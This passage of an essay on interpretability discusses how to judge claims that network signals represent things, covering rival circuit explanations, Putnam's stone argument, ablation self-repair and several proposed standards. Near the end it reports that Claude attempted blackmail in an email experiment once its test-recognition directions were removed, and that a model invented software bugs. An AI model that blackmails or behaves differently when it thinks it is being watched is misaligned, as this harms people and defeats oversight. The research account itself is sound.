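Méloux and colleagues found that larger networks had more explanations: as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to about 910,000. No network had only one. Networks that had to compute several functions at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four functions. This offers some hope that language models, which do so many things, will also have fewer. But the researchers also found 3,209 circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

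These totals exaggerate the disagreement a little. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they put the same algorithm in different places, but both could be right if the network contains two copies of a variable. A network could even use two algorithms side by side. However, a network with six hidden neurons can't contain tens of thousands of separate mechanisms, so most of the readings must be rival descriptions of the same activity. The problem extends beyond tiny networks. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the map between a given network and a given algorithm isn't unique in general.

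### Putnam's argument about ordinary objects

Philosophers met this problem long before language models existed. In the 1960s Hilary Putnam helped develop the idea that having a mind means carrying out the right computation. In an early version, a physical system carries out a computation if one can map its states onto the computation's states so that they follow each other in the right order. In 1988 Putnam argued that this condition is far too easy to meet, because every ordinary object would then carry out the computations of every finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them.

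For example, a simple traffic light goes from red to green to amber and back to red. A stone warming in the sun never has exactly the same temperature twice, so one can assign a colour to each temperature.

| Time | Stone's temperature | Assigned state |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | 15.0°C | red |
| 9:01 | 15.1°C | green |
| 9:02 | 15.2°C | amber |
| 9:03 | 15.3°C | red |
| 9:04 | 15.4°C | green |
| 9:05 | 15.5°C | amber |

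If "red" means being at 15.0°C or 15.3°C, and the other colours are defined in the same way, the stone always goes from red to green. If the temperatures were grouped differently, the same stone would carry out a washing machine's programme. If content depended on the computation a system carries out, the stone's states could be about traffic or laundry, and nothing would determine which.

David Chalmers replied that carrying out a computation also depends on what would have happened in other circumstances. A traffic light would go from amber to red even if someone had started it at amber, and pressing the pedestrian button can change what it does next. The table covers only the temperatures the stone actually had, so it leaves out these other cases.

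Chalmers found that this requirement isn't enough. An object with a dial and a clock could meet it for any automaton without inputs, because the dial could record the starting state, the clock could count the steps, and one could assign a state to every pair of readings. As *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* explains, he therefore also required that the automaton's states have several components, and that the system have parts whose effects on each other match the relations between those components. A traffic light has a timer, a button and lamps that affect each other in the right ways, while a stone has no such parts.

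Chalmers's reply deals with the stone but not with the untrained language models. Interchange interventions already test what would happen in other circumstances, and the untrained models pass these tests when φ is used. They also seem to have the right parts, but only because φ can count any scrambled combination of neurons as a part. The reply therefore needs a rule about which parts are allowed. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* suggests approaching such questions through generalisation and prediction, which fits the fact that φ fails on new names.

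The proof by Sutter and colleagues is also much narrower than Putnam's claim. A stone doesn't meet its assumptions, because a stone keeps little information about what has happened to it and can't produce a choice of outputs. Dennett's test for real patterns gives another reason to reject reading the stone's temperatures as the colours of a traffic light, since listing the colour for each temperature takes as many entries as listing the temperatures. By the same reasoning, the length of a complicated φ should count towards the length of any explanation that relies on it.

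### When other parts repair the damage

Besides making a network seem to use something it doesn't, interventions can hide something it does use. Hu and colleagues cite Rushing and Nanda's finding that when researchers switch off attention heads in a language model, later components partly compensate. The amount of this self-repair varies from one input to another.

Suppose one attention head normally adds 4 to a model's score for "Paris". When a researcher switches it off, a later head adds 3 more than usual, so the score falls by only 1. She might conclude that the first head hardly matters, although it normally contributes most of the score. On another prompt, the later head might not add more, and the score would fall by the full 4.

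Such a head could fail a test of use like Harding's, which checks whether the output gets worse when the information disappears, even though the model was using its signal. A better experiment would hold the later head at its normal value while switching off the earlier one. The drop of 4 would then show what the earlier head contributes in normal operation. The drop of 1 is still useful because it predicts what happens if someone removes the head from a working model.

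An intervention can also exaggerate a part's role. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on zebra finches in which suddenly silencing one brain region disrupted singing at once, while permanent damage to the same region caused problems that later went away. The sudden silencing had disturbed downstream circuits. A researcher who saw only the effect of silencing might have thought that the region was essential for producing the song. Because the size of an effect depends on how the rest of the system reacts, even someone who thinks that a signal's content depends only on its consumers has a reason to study more of the system.

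### Three levels of representation

Since no single test is enough, several groups have proposed broader standards. Baker and colleagues divide ideas of representation into three levels. At Level 1, a state represents whatever it carries information about, so someone's heart rate represents how excited they are. This standard is easy to apply and rules out only states that have no real statistical connection to what they supposedly represent. But it makes misrepresentation impossible and gives most states many contents.

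Level 2 concerns information that a system could use. It must matter for the system's goals or be in a format that the system's other parts could read, and usually both. For a rat looking for cheese in a maze, the texture of the walls doesn't normally matter, but it does if the rat could climb out. Level 2 would exclude a state that only a very powerful decoder could read. But the researcher has to assume what the goal is and what the rest of the system can read, and Level 2 offers no way to settle disagreements about these assumptions.

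Level 3 requires that the system use the state. Electrical stimulation of the brain's face area makes people see face-like images, and damage there impairs face recognition, which is evidence that the brain uses activity in that area. This standard would exclude the unneeded tense signals that Ravichander and colleagues found, if nothing in the network used them. It also allows for mistakes that better information wouldn't prevent. Someone who puts on glasses that flip the image still receives plenty of information about where a cup is, but reaches to the wrong side because the brain uses that information wrongly.

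The drawback of Level 3 is that precise interventions are difficult, and even a successful one may not determine the signal's content, as the continuing disagreement about the frog's signal for prey shows. Baker and colleagues think the levels suit different projects and don't consider the higher ones better.

One suggestion for language models is that a state counts as a representation at Level 3 if changing it predictably affects the output. This test is too weak, because with a complex φ even an untrained model passes it, and so does the false gender feature. Level 3 also needs a rule about how researchers may pick out the state they change.

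### From decodable information to an organised mechanism

The principles that Hu and colleagues propose supply part of such a rule. They separate four claims that are easy to run together. In the example of the mango, the claims would be:

1. A probe can recover who the giver is from the model's activations.
2. The model uses this information to choose the next name.
3. The signal has a particular role, such as making later heads avoid the giver's name.
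4. The signal and the other parts depend on each other in a particular way, for instance because earlier heads first have to notice which name appears twice.

None of these claims follows from the ones before it. Swapping the signal might support claim 2 without showing whether the signal makes later heads avoid one name or promote the other. To decide, a researcher would need a test where the two accounts lead to different predictions. For example, she could add a third person to the sentence. If the signal only makes later heads avoid "Kristi", the other two names should be about equally likely. If it promotes "Juana", that name should be more likely than the third.

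An experiment on mice shows why claim 4 needs tests of its own. Before a mouse makes a learned movement, activity in both halves of a motor area predicts the movement. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity quickly recovered. When they silenced both, the activity hadn't recovered by the time the mouse had to move. So each half can maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which silencing only one half could not have shown.

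Hu and colleagues add that researchers should treat their method of measurement as part of the evidence and check what stays the same across different conditions and networks. The first recommendation matters for φ because the choice of map helped produce the result. The second would count against features that appear in one autoencoder but not in another.

This programme would rule out calling something a plan or a belief just because one probe or one intervention worked. But it needs many experiments, sets no threshold for success, and could continue indefinitely, because researchers may have to return to an earlier question after each result. Hu and colleagues accept that a single study may answer only some of the questions. Their principles also concern mechanisms more than content, so a researcher who satisfied all of them would still need a condition like Harding's to say when a signal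 is mistaken.

### Behaviour before mechanism

Friedman and Duede think researchers should first observe what a model does in many contexts, and only then look inside for an explanation. They borrow an example about weakly electric fish from a 2017 neuroscience paper by Krakauer and colleagues. Scientists had studied how these fish process electrical signals that cover the whole body. They did not realise that prey produces much narrower signals until they watched the fish hunt. When they tested the fish with narrower signals, they found a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed.

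For a language model, the context is mainly a conversation. Friedman and Duede list four things researchers can vary: the model's weights or standing instructions, the prompt, the tools the model can use, and how much of the earlier conversation it retains. In one study they describe, Geng and colleagues asked models whether to ban single-use plastics and had them choose between disposable and reusable cutlery. The models then debated such issues or read about them before facing the same questions again. Both their stated views and their choices shifted. Friedman and Duede point out that one can report this result, and decide to monitor long conversations more closely, without claiming that the models have beliefs.

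They also want severe tests, meaning tests that a hypothesis would almost certainly fail if it were false. The problem with φ was that its interchange test wasn't severe. Untrained models passed it, so passing was almost guaranteed whether or not the model tracked the giver.

Under Friedman and Duede's standard, meeting Herrmann and Levinstein's four requirements in a narrow range of contexts would not be enough to call a signal a belief, since it might be an acceptance that changes with the stakes. This limits conclusions to the contexts studied because, as they admit, behaviour in one context may not carry over to another. They regard this caution as a strength.

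Behaviour alone can also be misleading if a model acts differently when it recognises a test. In the email experiment, Claude attempted blackmail only after researchers removed the directions for "fake" and similar words. Looking inside a model can therefore show researchers which contexts to test. Without doing so here, they might not have learned that recognising the test could change Claude's behaviour.

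### The scope of each standard

The table orders the standards by how much of the functional pattern a researcher has to study. One standard is causal abstraction with a limit on φ, such as a comparison with an untrained network.

| Standard | Scope | What would fail | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues, Level 1 | The link from inputs to the signal | A state unrelated to its supposed subject | No room for error, and too many contents |
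| Baker and colleagues, Level 2 | A task, and consumers that could read the signal | Information that is useless or unreadable | The researcher has to assume the task and the reader |
| Baker and colleagues, Level 3 | Actual consumers | A signal that nothing uses | Difficult interventions that may not settle the content |
| Causal abstraction with a limited map | The circuit | An algorithm whose variables respond wrongly to swaps | Several rival algorithms may pass |
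| Hu and colleagues | The circuit, compared across conditions and networks | A part that matters but has no established role | Many experiments and no fixed end |
| Friedman and Duede | The whole system in its surroundings | A "belief" that appears in only some contexts | Conclusions may not carry over to new contexts |

Most of these standards support evidential claims, because they concern what researchers need to know before saying what a signal is about. The levels come closest to constitutive claims, since they also define what counts as a representation. None of the standards requires a particular history, although Baker and colleagues note that some researchers at Level 3 want evidence that a selection process supported the signal's role.

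A standard with a wider scope isn't stricter in every respect. Dennett's chess program might do well in tests of its behaviour against many opponents, but it has no signal about getting its queen out early that could pass at Level 3. Conversely, Claude's signal for line length could pass at Level 3 without being anything like a belief.

### Whether prediction and control are enough

An engineer may think it doesn't matter that 45,000 other explanations fit a network equally well, as long as hers lets her predict what the network will do and change it when necessary. Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously. They point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe different underlying entities but make identical predictions. Engineers can use classical mechanics without deciding which formulation is right.

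The engineer is right if the rival explanations agree about the results of everything she might do. The XOR network has only four basic inputs, so she can check them all and use whichever explanation she likes. But nobody can check every input to a language model, and people mostly want explanations for the cases they haven't checked. A map φ trained on sentences about Juana and Kristi stops controlling the model's answers when the person who gets the mango is called Tom. Rival explanations can also require different repairs, as with the three chess programs that bring their queens out early for different reasons. An engineer who cares about prediction and control therefore has her own reasons to run the harder tests, including tests on new inputs, comparisons with untrained networks and checks for self-repair.

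Some interpretations may remain tied after every possible test. Someone who thinks every signal has a definite content will say at most one of them is right, while Dennett would say there may be no further fact to find. The engineer doesn't have to take sides, but she should limit her claims to what the evidence supports. She can report that an edit stopped a model from inventing software bugs in 98 of 100 new tasks, but if another interpretation fits the same evidence, she can't also say that the edit removed the model's belief that nobody would notice.
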